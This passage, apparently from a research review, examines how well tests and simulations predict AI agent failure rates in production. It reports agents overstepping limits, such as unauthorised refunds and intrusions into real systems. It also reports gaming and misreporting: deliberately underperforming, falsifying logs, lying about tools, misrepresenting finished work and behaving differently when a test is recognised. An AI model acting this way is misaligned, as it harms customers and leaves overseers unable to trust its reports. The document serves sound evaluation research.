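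The 9.33% average is misleading, because the totals for each kind of work show that all the failures it counts came from one kind, artifact recovery. This work required the agent to look for a missing file only in approved places and to report the task as blocked if the file wasn't there. It produced 78 failures, but only 50 of its runs combined an omitted rule with an available tool, so at least 28 of the failures must have happened with the rule intact. The whole experiment had only 28 such failures, so agents broke an intact rule in 28 of 50 runs (56%) of artifact recovery and in none of the 250 comparable runs in the other five kinds of work.

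Artifact recovery resembles the impossible tasks in the incident reports because the agent runs out of authorised ways to proceed and is supposed to stop. Agents don't always fail in this situation. In one of the ten new jobs, restoring an earlier version of some software, the authorised check also failed, but every agent that still had the rule obeyed it.

Artifact recovery alone can account for most of the failure rate in a production estimate. Suppose the rule is missing in 1% of runs, the tool is always available, and production has the same mix of work as the first experiment. The failure rate would be 0.01 × 55% + 0.99 × 9.33%, or 9.8%, and nearly all the failures would occur with the rule in view. Without artifact recovery, the rate would be 0.01 × 46%, or 0.46%. Ying and colleagues warn that each model's pooled rate across the eight conditions isn't a deployment rate, because every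 condition gets equal weight.

Customer refunds were among the ten new kinds of work, and 12 of the 25 refund runs (48%) ended in an unauthorised transfer. Failure rates ranged from 20% to 100% across the ten kinds of work and from 30% to 92% across the five models. A shop couldn't adopt the 48% as its own conditional rate, even if it used one of these models, because the researchers made sure that the rule was missing, the pressure was high and the refund tool worked whenever the agent called it.

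Their summaries may also have encouraged failure. In the software job, the summary left out the ban on restoring the earlier version but mentioned that that version was available. Santos-Grueiro's stricter test, which found no unsafe proposals in 90 rows, may have discouraged failure, because its tool descriptions hinted at the rule. An ordinary summary could either encourage or discourage failure.

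### Recognising a test

An agent that recognises a test may fail at a different rate than it would in production, even if the test matches a shop's tools and rules. Williams and colleagues measured three signs of recognition in OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They gave separate copies of the model complete records of runs and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. They searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment evaluation, meaning a test of whether it deceives, cheats or otherwise acts against its developers' intentions. The third sign was metagaming.

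Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) define metagaming as reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario's own story (*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, OpenAI alignment blog). The term covers more than the belief that one is being tested. A refund agent would be metagaming if it asked for approval because a hidden grader might check, or because it expected a monitor to read its actions in real use.

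| Sign | Traditional evaluations | Production conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Separate copy of the model classes the run as a test | 98.9% to 100% | 5.38% |
| Reasoning states that this is an alignment evaluation | 1.20% to 26.80% of alignment evaluations | 0.018% |
| Metagaming | 0.84% to 76.0% | 0.12% |

The ranges cover different groups of evaluations. The highest metagaming rates, 62% to 76%, came from alignment evaluations, the tests a forecaster of misbehaviour would most want to use.

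The first row measures what GPT-5.2 can recognise when asked, which may be more than it notices while working. The detector relied largely on obvious signs of a test, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Many of its false alarms in production seem to have come from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

The relevant row depends on when recognition changes behaviour. Suppose an agent never fails once it recognises a test. If it recognises only the 26.8% of tests that its reasoning identifies as tests, the true failure rate is about 1.4 times the measured rate. If it silently recognises 98.9% of tests, the true rate is about 90 times the measured rate. The detector's figures alone can't distinguish between these cases, because they don't show whether recognising a test changed what the agent did.

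There is some evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that recognising alignment tests causally influenced how often OpenAI's o3 misbehaved in earlier experiments. In Williams and colleagues' study, an automated monitor judged that thoughts about testing or oversight affected the model's decisions more often in alignment evaluations than in simulated deployments, where the model wrote new replies to real conversations. The monitor could assess only the model's actions and written reasoning, so it would miss any influence that didn't appear in either.

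Recognising a test doesn't always make a model look safer, because the model may guess wrongly which behaviour earns a good grade. OpenAI's blog post compares o3 at a late stage of its capabilities training with the released model in several test scenarios.

| Scenario | Metagaming, before and after | Misaligned actions, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log | 54.9%, 2.7% | 95.2%, 0.7% |
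| Underperforming on purpose | 23.5%, 54.5% | 1.7%, 10.8% |

Metagaming and misaligned actions fell together in the log scenario and rose together in the other scenario. The fall in the log scenario may mean that o3 learned to behave well for good reasons, or only that it stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader. When OpenAI trained o3 to reason about a set of rules against covert behaviour, its rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%, but OpenAI acknowledges that the model's better recognition of tests may have confounded this result.

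A model may also behave worse in a test because it believes its actions have no real effects. In one incident in Bouke's audit, Google's Gemini intruded into real systems three times during security testing, and stopped each time once it recognised that the target was real. If agents take more risks when they believe they are in an exercise, a test will overstate how often they cause harm in real use. The size and even the direction of the bias can therefore differ between tests.

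Tests that use real conversations avoid many of the cues. In simulated deployments, Williams and colleagues found that all three signs occurred at rates within a factor of 2.6 of production. Such tests are less likely to make the agent behave unusually, but similar rates of recognition don't guarantee similar rates of failure, so failure rates have to be checked separately.

Metagaming also occurs in real use. Schoen and Nitishinskaya manually confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of OpenAI's internal coding conversations and about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT replies. These figures come from different models and count different units, so they don't show that coding agents metagame less often.

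### The comparison with software vulnerabilities

Software security has long counted flaws separately from attacks. *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild*, a study by Cyentia Institute with the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), found that attackers had been seen exploiting only about 6% of published vulnerabilities (CVEs). Tenable's *EPSS Shows Strong Performance in Predicting Exploits* puts the number seen exploited at 13,807 as of July 2024. Fewer than 5% of those were used against more than 10% of organisations.

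More recent figures support the same conclusion. In *State of Exploitation 1H 2026*, the security company VulnCheck counted about 200 vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026 that attackers exploited within 31 days of publication. The number was about the same in 2024 and 2025, but the number of published vulnerabilities has grown sharply, so attackers now exploit a smaller share of them that early.

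Attack code can work without anyone ever using it. VulnCheck found exploits for 10,480 of the vulnerabilities that received identifiers in 2025. That year it added 884 vulnerabilities to its list of those known to be exploited, and 47.7% of them, about 420, had 2025 identifiers. That is about 4% of the number with exploits. Some of the exploit code was AI-generated and didn't work, and attackers may use some of the rest later.

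These shares are probably too low, because they count only observed exploitation. The US standards agency NIST cautions in *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2025) that lists of known exploited vulnerabilities may be incomplete. A share of vulnerabilities also doesn't measure how likely an attack on a particular company's computers is, since one popular flaw can affect thousands of organisations.

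FIRST's Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a given vulnerability within a set period. According to the Cyentia Institute, a company that prioritized every vulnerability scoring at least 0.1 would cover 80% of the exploited ones, and half of those it prioritized would be exploited. Researchers can check these scores against records of which vulnerabilities attackers used, but an auditor of agents who has only a list of ingredients for failure can't make that check.

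The comparison supports the general point that counting weaknesses is not a way to count harms, but it would be wrong to apply the 6% to agents. Most software flaws cause a security breach only if an attacker exploits them, and attackers ignore most flaws. Agents can fail without an attacker, as they did in Ying and colleagues' experiment, where more than half of the runs ended in a forbidden action when the rule was missing and the tool was available.

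## Have failure rates predicted from public data been checked against production?

OpenAI has checked this for its chat assistant, ChatGPT. In June 2026, Sheahan and Carroll compared failure rates on an old public set of conversations with the rates in the company's private traffic, and Williams and colleagues reported related results. No other AI company appears to have published such a test, and outsiders can't repeat this one because it requires OpenAI's private conversations. Several public collections of agent sessions exist, but nobody appears to have tested whether failure rates in any of them match those in production.

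### The WildChat test

The public set is WildChat, which contains 1 million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators offered people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for permission to publish their chats without identifying details. In Sheahan and Carroll's sample, about 67% of the chats had at most two messages from the user, and 3% were a single greeting.

The researchers randomly sampled about 100,000 conversations, removed the last reply from each and had a current model write a new one. They did this with five OpenAI models: o3 and the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. A grader based on GPT-5 Thinking then checked every new reply for 19 kinds of failure. They estimated the production rates of the same failures from about 200,000 or more real conversations per model.

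Eleven of the 19 failures are disallowed content, such as hate or help with violence. The other eight are forms of misalignment, such as inventing facts, claiming to have finished unfinished work or misreporting what a tool returned. None of the 19 is an action with an outside effect. A shop could use the test to estimate how often a model falsely claims to have issued a refund, but not how often it issues one without approval.

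This method runs the model on public WildChat conversations and counts failures rather than risk ingredients. The conversations stand in for the situations that users create in production. The researchers don't need to know which ingredients matter, because anything in a conversation can affect the model's new reply. But the test can't show failures caused by an ingredient that WildChat lacks, such as a refund tool.

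### How close the predictions came

The two publications cover different sets of models, so their figures don't belong in one series.

| Result | Sheahan and Carroll | Williams and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 |
| Error in absolute rates | 95% of predictions within about 11× | Mean of 2.44× |
| Correlation with production rates | 0.65 | Positive |
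| Ranking of models | Mean rank correlation of 0.57 | 63.9% of pairs in the right order |
| Mean error for misalignment, reasoning visible | 3.6× | 2.5× |
| Mean error for misalignment, reasoning hidden | 4.0× | 3.1× |

An error of 1.04 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 11. If the same error applied to the shop, and the predicted rate were 10 failures per 100,000 sessions, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.9 to 110. At a million sessions a month, that is between 9 and 1,100 failures. The shop couldn't set a budget from such a wide range, but it could still tell common failures from very rare ones, because the rates in the test spanned four orders of magnitude.

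For the three models, the mean error was 2.44× with WildChat and 1.75× with recent production conversations. The old public chats made the predictions worse, but by less than one might expect from their age.

Chance accounts for some of the error. If a failure occurs in 5 of every 100,000 conversations, a perfect simulation of 100,000 conversations would find between two and nine cases about 93% of the time. Finding two would be a 2.5× error due to chance alone.

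The correlation of 0.65, pooled across all failures and models, measures how well predictions from WildChat separated frequent failures from infrequent ones. If the rates follow a bell curve on the scale used, these predictions would put two randomly chosen rates in the right order about 73% of the time.

Sheahan and Carroll tested whether WildChat ranks models correctly by ordering the five models by production rate and by WildChat rate for each of 18 failures. The mean rank correlation between the two orders was 0.57, where 1 would mean identical orders, which is better than chance. Swapping the best and third-best of five models gives a correlation of 0.6, so a typical ranking contained a mistake of about that size. In the three-model analysis, WildChat rates correctly identified which of two models was better on a given failure 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

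GPT-5.1 had learned to use its web search tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking. When GPT-5.1 wrote new replies to old WildChat conversations, it did this about as often as it had in production, even though the original conversations could not have contained this failure.

The rows on hidden reasoning matter most for outside auditors, who usually can't see a model's full written reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the mean error only slightly, and the difference was not statistically significant for the three models. But the error roughly tripled for one failure, concealing uncertainty, which a grader can't judge without knowing that the model had doubts.

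Sheahan and Carroll also ranked 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts, using GPT-5.4 Thinking as the judge. Eleven of these models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models in synthetic conversations, and the two methods agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs. This is far better than the agreement Li and colleagues found among safety benchmarks, but it is agreement between two tests, and Sheahan and Carroll had no production rates for the other companies' models. They suggest that both rankings may mostly reflect ordinary failures, such as made-up facts and badly judged refusals.

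### The shortfall on agent-related failures

Of the eight misalignment failures, Sheahan and Carroll consider six the most relevant to agents: misrepresenting completed work, promising to work in the background, fabricating facts, lying about tools, calculator hacking and concealing uncertainty. They report that errors for these six were about 37 times as large as for the other 13 failures.

That figure is hard to reconcile with their mean error of 3.6× for misalignment as a whole. A multiplicative error is always at least 1×, so errors 37 times as large as the others must average at least 37×. But if the mean error across eight failures is 3.6×, the errors for six of them can average at most (8 × 3.6 − 2) / 6, or about 4.5×, even if the predictions for the other two were perfect.

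The paper's appendices don't explain the discrepancy, but the two figures may use different kinds of average. Six failures and five models make 30 predictions. In an invented example where 29 are off by 2× and one is off by 2,000×, the ordinary mean error is 69×, but the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms, is only 2.5×. If every prediction for the other failures is off by 2×, the average error for these six is 34 times larger by the ordinary mean but only slightly larger by the geometric mean.

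OpenAI may average errors geometrically. For the predictions from production conversations, the GPT-5.4 rates that Williams and colleagues published give an arithmetic mean error of 2.6× and a geometric mean of 1.75×. The geometric mean matches the mean they report for three models, although this could be a coincidence. Alternatively, "37×" may be a mistake for "37%".

The safest conclusion is that WildChat predicted the six agent-related failures less accurately, by an unknown amount. A separate score that allows for chance in rare events also showed significantly larger errors for these six. If a few very large errors explain the 37× figure, WildChat may be usable for most of these failures, but an auditor without production data couldn't tell which predictions had those errors.

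Even a small prediction error on these six would be weak evidence about agents that take many steps, because the production rates came from ChatGPT, and lying about a tool in a chat is a narrower problem than misusing one during an hour of unsupervised work.

### Forecasts from OpenAI's own conversations

The WildChat test is a variant of deployment simulation, a method OpenAI developed for its private data. To forecast how GPT-5.4 would behave, Williams and colleagues took users' conversations with GPT-5.2, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message and had GPT-5.4 write the next reply. They graded the replies for 20 kinds of failure, then compared the failure rates with those in GPT-5.4's real traffic from 7 to 21 days after its release.

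The team first registered its forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release. On April 20, after the release, it registered new forecasts from an improved simulation. Nobody on the team looked at the real rates until April 21, so the revised forecasts were blind to the outcome. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

Across 60 combinations of failure and model, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, forecasts with that correlation would put two random rates in the right order about 86% of the time. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5×, with the largest errors roughly ten times that size.

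The simulation was not clearly better than a simple forecast that the new model would fail exactly as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer on 11 of the 20 failures and the simple forecast on 9. The median error, calculated from the published rates, is about 1.5× for both. The registered comparison scored each forecast by how surprising the observed counts would be if the forecast were true, and the simulation showed no overall gain (p = 0.66).

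| Failure | GPT-5.2 in production | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Misrepresenting completed work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

All rates in the table are per 100,000 replies. The simulation correctly predicted that the rate of lying about tools would triple, which the simple forecast missed by definition. But it predicted that the rate of fabricated facts would fall, and the rate rose. That error alone was enough to make the simulation's overall score worse than the simple forecast's. The simulation also predicted that calculator hacking would nearly disappear, but the actual rate was 21 times its forecast. The simple forecast was off by a factor of about 3.

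The simulation beat the simple forecast on 8 of the 11 failures whose rate changed by at least 1.5×, but on only 3 of the other 9. A company that already knows its failure rates may therefore gain little from simulating a similar model, except a warning of large changes. Outsiders don't know the old rates, so even an imprecise simulation may be an improvement for them.

### Adversarial prompts against production rates

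Williams and colleagues also tested how well an adversarial benchmark, OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, predicts failure rates in production. It consists of user requests that had made OpenAI's earlier models misbehave, so it is a sample selected by outcome, like the patients in a case-control study. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, cautions that error rates on these prompts don't represent average production traffic.

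The published numbers for GPT-5.4 show how far apart the two can be. The table converts all rates to failures per 100,000.

| Failure | Benchmark's raw rate | Forecast from the benchmark | Forecast from simulation | Production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 6,700 | 53.9 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 21,000 | 47.6 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 5,700 | 18.6 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 2,900 | 23.7 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
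| Violence | 16,900 | 12.1 | 11.5 | 13.7 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 3,400 | 6.6 | 7.9 | 12.3 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0 | 0.7 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Self-harm | 1,300 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

For each type of failure the benchmark recorded, its raw rate was about 60 to 1,200 times the production rate, so no single correction factor could fix the estimates. The benchmark recorded no failures for two problems that occurred in production. It also ranked failures in the wrong order, with violence second most common in the benchmark but fifth in production.

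The third column shows forecasts that require production records for earlier models. For each failure, Williams and colleagues fitted a relationship between benchmark scores and production rates for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, then used it to convert GPT-5.4's score into a forecast. This lowers the median error to about 1.9×, compared with 1.5× for the simulation on the same nine failures. For the two failures with a benchmark score of zero, the forecasts are too low by about 16× and at least 30×.

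Even if a benchmark's failure rates are very different from those in production, it can still be useful to a company that knows how past scores compared with its production failure rates. An outside auditor has the scores but not the production records, so they can't convert the scores into production rates.

The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that the simulation correctly predicted whether rates would rise or fall from one model to the next 92% of the time, compared with 54% for standard tests. These percentages represent 12 and 7 of 13 cases, and they cover only disallowed content whose rate changed by at least 1.5×.

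| Cases | Simulation correct | Challenging Prompts correct |
|---|---|---|
| Change of at least 1.5× | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| Smaller change | 8 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| All | 20 of 27 | 16 of 27 |

Three of the benchmark's six misses in the first row concern extremism. No model failed any of its extremism prompts, so the scores tied at zero, and Williams and colleagues counted each tie as a miss. That is fair, because a benchmark whose score never changes can't predict a change. But without extremism, the simulation is right in 9 of 10 cases and the benchmark in 7, a gap that chance could easily produce.

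A forecaster also doesn't know in advance which rates will change a lot. Over all 27 cases, the simulation was right 74% of the time and the benchmark 59%. Across all kinds of failure, including misalignment, the simulation predicted the direction of large changes correctly 84% of the time.

### Where the errors came from

A simulation's results can differ from production because the test setup differs from the real product, or because users have different conversations with the new model than with the old one. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by running GPT-5.4 on its own production conversations as well as on GPT-5.2's. When GPT-5.4 runs on its own conversations, any difference from production comes from the setup, and they call this difference environment error. The difference between the two simulations measures the effect of the shift in conversations.

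Suppose, with invented numbers, that a failure occurs 30 times per 100,000 replies in production. The simulation produces 10 with GPT-5.4's own conversations and 15 with GPT-5.2's. The environment cut the estimate to a third of the true rate, and the shift in conversations then raised it by a factor of 1.5. The final estimate is half the true rate, closer than the environment error alone would leave it, so a forecast can be close to the truth because its errors partly cancel.

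In the real data, the environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5×. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from the production system, a problem they say they have since fixed.

This is more encouraging for OpenAI, which can copy its own product, than for an outside auditor. Sheahan and Carroll ran the WildChat test with the safety systems that OpenAI uses in production. An auditor who sends WildChat prompts to a model through its public interface would probably leave out some of those systems, along with ChatGPT's own instructions and tools. The published errors of 2.44× and 11× don't include any error caused by these omissions.

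The production rate also changes over time. For a typical failure, Williams and colleagues found that the rate varied more from week to week with the same model than from one model to the next. OpenAI changes ChatGPT's instructions while a model is in use, and users change what they ask. A forecast that matches the production rate for one fortnight could therefore be wrong the following month, even if the model stays the same.

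### Simulating an agent's tools

A researcher needs only the earlier messages in a chat to have a model generate a new reply. But an agent's next step may depend on files, databases and websites that have changed since the original run, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the researcher wants to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model simulate the results of the agent's tool calls.

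They used about 120,000 trajectories in which OpenAI's employees had worked with its coding agent, Codex. The model that imitated the tools received four kinds of help:

- the original trajectory, so that the same call could return the same result
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands
- a database of tool calls and results from other conversations
- access to network services that let it read but not change anything

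A separate model then saw the real and simulated endings of the same trajectory and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the tool simulator had none of this help and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all of it, compared with 50% for guessing.

A result near 50% means this judge couldn't tell the endings apart. It doesn't prove that the agent fails equally often in both, since a rare failure could become twice as common without making the typical ending look odd. So OpenAI also compared failure rates directly. When GPT-5.4 continued its own earlier Codex work with simulated tools, OpenAI described its misalignment rates as "just about, within error bars" of the real ones.

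This comparison is the closest thing to a production check for an agent, but it tests only the environment. The model and the conversations were the same on both sides, so it doesn't show whether the simulation can predict how a new model will behave. Williams and colleagues did forecast rates for GPT-5.5, but they don't compare those forecasts with the model's later behaviour. All the data were also private, and few outsiders could get the same four kinds of help.

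OpenAI has continued to use the method for its releases. In the *GPT-5.5 System Card*, it called its simulation of ChatGPT traffic "still experimental" and said the biases were sometimes significant. For internal coding work, it estimated that 0.01% of final turns reached the second-highest severity level with both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and none reached the highest. OpenAI treats these figures as evidence about its own internal use, because outside customers use the model differently. It again made forecasts from both ChatGPT and internal coding traffic for GPT-5.6. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks produced about half as many high-severity flags for GPT-6 Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol. Only real traffic from the two models could confirm that ranking.

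### What carries over to other products

The rates OpenAI treated as true came from a filtered part of ChatGPT's traffic. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out Temporary Chats, employees, ChatGPT Enterprise, Codex, conversations with attached files and all traffic from the API, the interface through which other companies build on OpenAI's models. A shop's refund agent would normally run through such an API, so the test didn't cover that kind of traffic, even when the shop uses the same model.

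Williams and colleagues say WildChat may also suit OpenAI's models particularly well, because its users were talking to earlier OpenAI models. They encourage other companies to test this on their own traffic.

The developer used its own grader to measure both rates. If the grader misses half of all failures in both WildChat and production, both rates are too low by half, but their ratio is still correct. False alarms are a bigger problem because they can distort the ratio. Suppose a failure truly occurs once per 100,000 replies in WildChat and five times per 100,000 in production, and the grader raises 20 false alarms per 100,000 in both. The measured rates are then 21 and 25, so the prediction appears to be off by 1.2× when it is really off by 5×.

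OpenAI had validated these graders for earlier reports, but it says in the GPT-5.5 report that removing personal details from conversations may have caused false positives for fabricated facts. When failures are rare, close agreement between two graded rates is weak evidence unless someone has also measured the grader's error rate.

The simulation also grades one reply at a time, whereas a shop cares about whole sessions. If an agent fails in 0.01% of replies and a session has 20 replies, between 0.01% and 0.2% of sessions contain a failure, depending on how much the failures cluster. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their forecasts for chat. That may not hold for agents on long tasks, where many later steps may build on one bad early decision.

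### Public agent sessions

Researchers who want to repeat the WildChat test for agents can now start from several collections of real sessions. *SWE-chat* (2026) contains almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who chose to publish their logs. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) studies 20,574 sessions from an earlier version of that set and another public source. The largest collection, *AgentLogs* (2026), has 635,886 sessions from 40,565 popular GitHub repositories, but nearly all the sessions are with GitHub's Copilot cloud agent.

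All of these sessions come from programmers working in public, and they contain little that resembles customer service work such as handling refunds. SWE-chat describes its contributors as early adopters who may not represent other users, so the sessions could have the same volunteer bias as UK Biobank.

One study has compared such collections with private production data, but only on how people use agents. Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026), in *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, analysed 4,782 sessions from users of programming tools made by their employer, JetBrains. Bug fixes and new features made up 93.8% of tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used coding benchmark, but only about 45% of users' messages in production. The other messages included questions about the code, planning and requests to run something. Three public collections of sessions, including SWE-chat,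 also differed visibly from the production data and from one another.

This doesn't prove that failure rates would differ as well. In a pilot experiment, Slinko and colleagues split 700 benchmark tasks into several messages to make them more like real sessions. The agents' costs roughly doubled, but the share of tasks they solved didn't change consistently. The experiment was small, with three runs per condition and no significance tests, and it measured whether agents solved the task, not whether they did something unsafe while working on it. WildChat also differs greatly from current ChatGPT use, yet many rates predicted from it were accurate to within a factor of three. Only a comparison of failure rates can show whether the same is true for a collection of agent sessions.

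Replaying agent sessions may also narrow the sample. *SWE-Together* (2026) turned real coding sessions into tasks that an agent can repeat and a program can check. Only 109 of 11,260 sessions (0.97%) passed the filters, which favoured mature public projects and work that could be tested locally. A researcher could keep more sessions by simulating the tools, since forecasting misbehaviour doesn't require a program that checks the finished code.

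The closest public counterpart to deployment simulation is *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), which continues real SWE-chat sessions to see whether an agent does more than the user asked. Its sample is better suited to finding failures than to estimating how often they occur. The researchers kept only English-language sessions with one agent, Claude Code, in which the agent had written all the code, and removed sessions with known misbehaviour. These filters reduced 5,851 sessions to 716. A random sample of 100 of these would have included about 31 from a single repository, so the researchers took at most four from each. The final 100 sessions cover 41 repositories but no longer reflect how much work each repository contributed. An estimate for production would have to reweight the sample to correct for these choices, and reweighting could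 not restore the sessions removed for misbehaviour.

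## What has been measured inside deployed agent systems?

OpenAI's comparisons mostly concern a chat assistant. There is less evidence from agents that organisations run for real work, and much of it counts something other than failures. *LatentRiskBench* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison, applying one auditing method to a benchmark and to four weeks of records from a company's marketing agent. Without safeguards, 87% of the benchmark's risky workflows ended in a policy violation, compared with 8% in deployment.

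### A campaign draft with internal prices

The marketing agent writes promotional copy, reads sales figures and customer data, and sends campaign drafts to an outside marketing platform. Sending a draft is routine, but if the agent has copied cost prices or profit margins from an internal document into the draft, sending it discloses them to the platform. Someone who checks only the last action may see an ordinary upload and miss the disclosure.

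Cong and colleagues call this state-dependent risk. Whether the action breaks policy depends on what happened earlier in the workflow, such as what went into the document, who will receive it and whether anyone approved it. The refund agent has the same problem, because the same payment breaks policy only when no approval is on file.

The benchmark has 100 workflows with this kind of violation, each paired with a harmless workflow that ends in the same action. The auditor is a language model that reconstructs the state of the workflow from the earlier steps and judges the last action. It caught 96 of the 100 violations and approved 94% of the harmless workflows. Given only the last action, the same model caught 9 violations.

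Cong and colleagues also looked for state-dependent risks in seven earlier benchmarks. Four of them, including InjecAgent, had none. AgentDojo had one among its 27 risky items. R-Judge, a set of recorded agent runs, had the highest share, at 14%. An auditor who relied on these benchmarks would conclude that such risks are rare.

### Why the deployed rate is 8% or 61%

Cong and colleagues report two measures. The outcome violation rate is the share of risky workflows whose outcome breaks policy, for instance because the internal prices reached the outside platform. Residual risk is the share in which the agent's final action would break policy and no safeguard blocks or corrects it. For the marketing agent, they replayed each flagged action in a sandbox and counted it only if the replay produced a violation.

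| Measure | Benchmark, no safeguards | Benchmark, rules applied to each step | Deployed agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome violation rate | 87% | 10% | 8% |
| Residual risk | 96% | 59% | 61% |

A draft containing internal prices counts toward residual risk once the agent proposes to send it, but it counts as an outcome violation only if harm follows. If every outcome violation also counts as residual risk, 53% of the deployed agent's risky workflows had a proposed violation but no recorded harm. A company that wants to know how often its prices leaked needs the count of outcome violations. If it is considering letting the agent work without human review, residual risk is more useful, because reviewers may be stopping such drafts now.

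The 8% may also leave out violations that took effect. In the benchmark, applying rules to each step stopped none of the state-dependent violations, yet the outcome violation rate fell from 87% to 10%. The 87% must include many state-dependent violations, because the benchmark has too few other risky workflows to produce a rate that high. The outcome judge therefore seems to have counted state-dependent violations when there were no safeguards, but missed most of them with the per-step rules in place. Cong and colleagues don't explain the difference.

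The sandbox replay isn't fully independent either, because it starts from the state the auditor reconstructed. If the auditor wrongly concludes that a draft contains internal prices, the replay could confirm the mistake. The auditor agreed closely with human reviewers on the benchmark, but Cong and colleagues don't report a similar check on the deployed agent's records.

A bigger problem is the denominator, which the appendix defines as risky workflows for both measures. In the benchmark, these are the workflows the researchers built a violation into, so an agent without safeguards scores close to 100%. The paper doesn't explain which of the marketing agent's workflows counted as risky. They could be all of its workflows, or only those an earlier check had flagged. If one workflow in ten was risky and the rest had no violations, the two rates would be 0.8% and 6.1% of all workflows.

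Neither the paper nor its appendix gives the number of trajectories audited. The 95% confidence interval around 8% would be about 4% to 15% with 100 independent trajectories, and about 6.5% to 10% with 1,000.

### The benchmark as a forecast

A forecast of the deployed agent's rates from the unguarded benchmark would have been off by a factor of 11 for outcome violations and 1.6 for residual risk. The version with rules on each step comes much closer, with factors of 1.3 and 1.03. But Cong and colleagues don't describe the marketing agent's safeguards. Residual risk also ranged from 20% to 96% across the seven setups they tested, so it's easy to find a close match after seeing the deployed agent's rates.

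Even the close match depends on how the benchmark's total is calculated. Besides the 100 state-dependent workflows, the benchmark has 24 in which the final action reveals the violation and 30 short ones with a visible risk. The published totals for all seven setups fit a calculation that gives the state-dependent group a weight of 24 instead of 100. With a weight of 100, residual risk under the step rules would be 79% instead of 59%, no longer close to the deployed agent's 61%.

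The benchmark and the deployment aren't independent. An earlier manual audit of the same marketing agent inspired the benchmark, and the 40 workflows in its e-commerce part came from the deployment's logs. The benchmark figures above come from the general part, which covers a wider range of office tasks. Still, the benchmark was built around a kind of failure already found in this agent, so finding it there again is weak evidence that the benchmark predicts failures in other deployments. A better test would use an agent whose failures had not informed the benchmark's design.

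Cong and colleagues treat the deployed audit as supporting evidence and the controlled benchmark as their main result. They also warn that the auditor's advantage over a check of the last action doesn't measure how common state-dependent risk is in ordinary traffic.

### Eight weeks of hidden failures in one assistant

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs, such as preparing a daily digest, and sends the results over WhatsApp and Discord. Between 9 April and 2 June 2026, Wu documented 22 incidents in which part of the system failed while the automatic checks reported no problem.

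| Type of failure | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quirks of the operating system | 1 | Scripts that worked on the Linux development system failed on macOS |
| Wrong assumptions in the code | 4 | A program couldn't find a settings file and ran without its filter for five days |
| Hidden or uninformative errors | 5 | A digest failed twice, but the alert left out the cause, an exhausted quota |
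| Fabrication | 4 | The assistant turned an error message into a report about a crisis at Hugging Face |
| Skipped steps and unreliable diagnostic tools | 8 | Nobody added a finished job to the schedule |

A person reading the assistant's output found about 70% of the failures. The system's 4,286 unit tests caught almost none, partly because a failure that a test caught at once would not have counted as hidden. Wu cautions that the 70% may reflect an unusually attentive operator. Wu classified the failures with Claude, the AI model that helped build and run the system, so the classification had no independent check.

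The failures stayed hidden for 13 hours to 60 days. In the longest case, backups to an external drive failed because macOS had denied access. macOS had also blocked the tools Wu used to investigate, and their empty output looked normal. A fault that began in May and stayed hidden for as long would not have been found by the time the study closed on 11 June. The study therefore can't show how long such failures usually stay hidden, and Wu acknowledges that it leaves out any that nobody had yet noticed.

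Wu doesn't say which incidents a benchmark could have contained, but the descriptions allow a rough answer. Three of the four fabrications would make good test cases for a model:

- The Hugging Face report came from error messages that had ended up among the assistant's research notes. A test could put similar messages in a model's context and check whether it invents a story about them.
- A system alert had entered the chat history, and the assistant responded by telling the user to change a macOS security setting, although the user had asked about something else.
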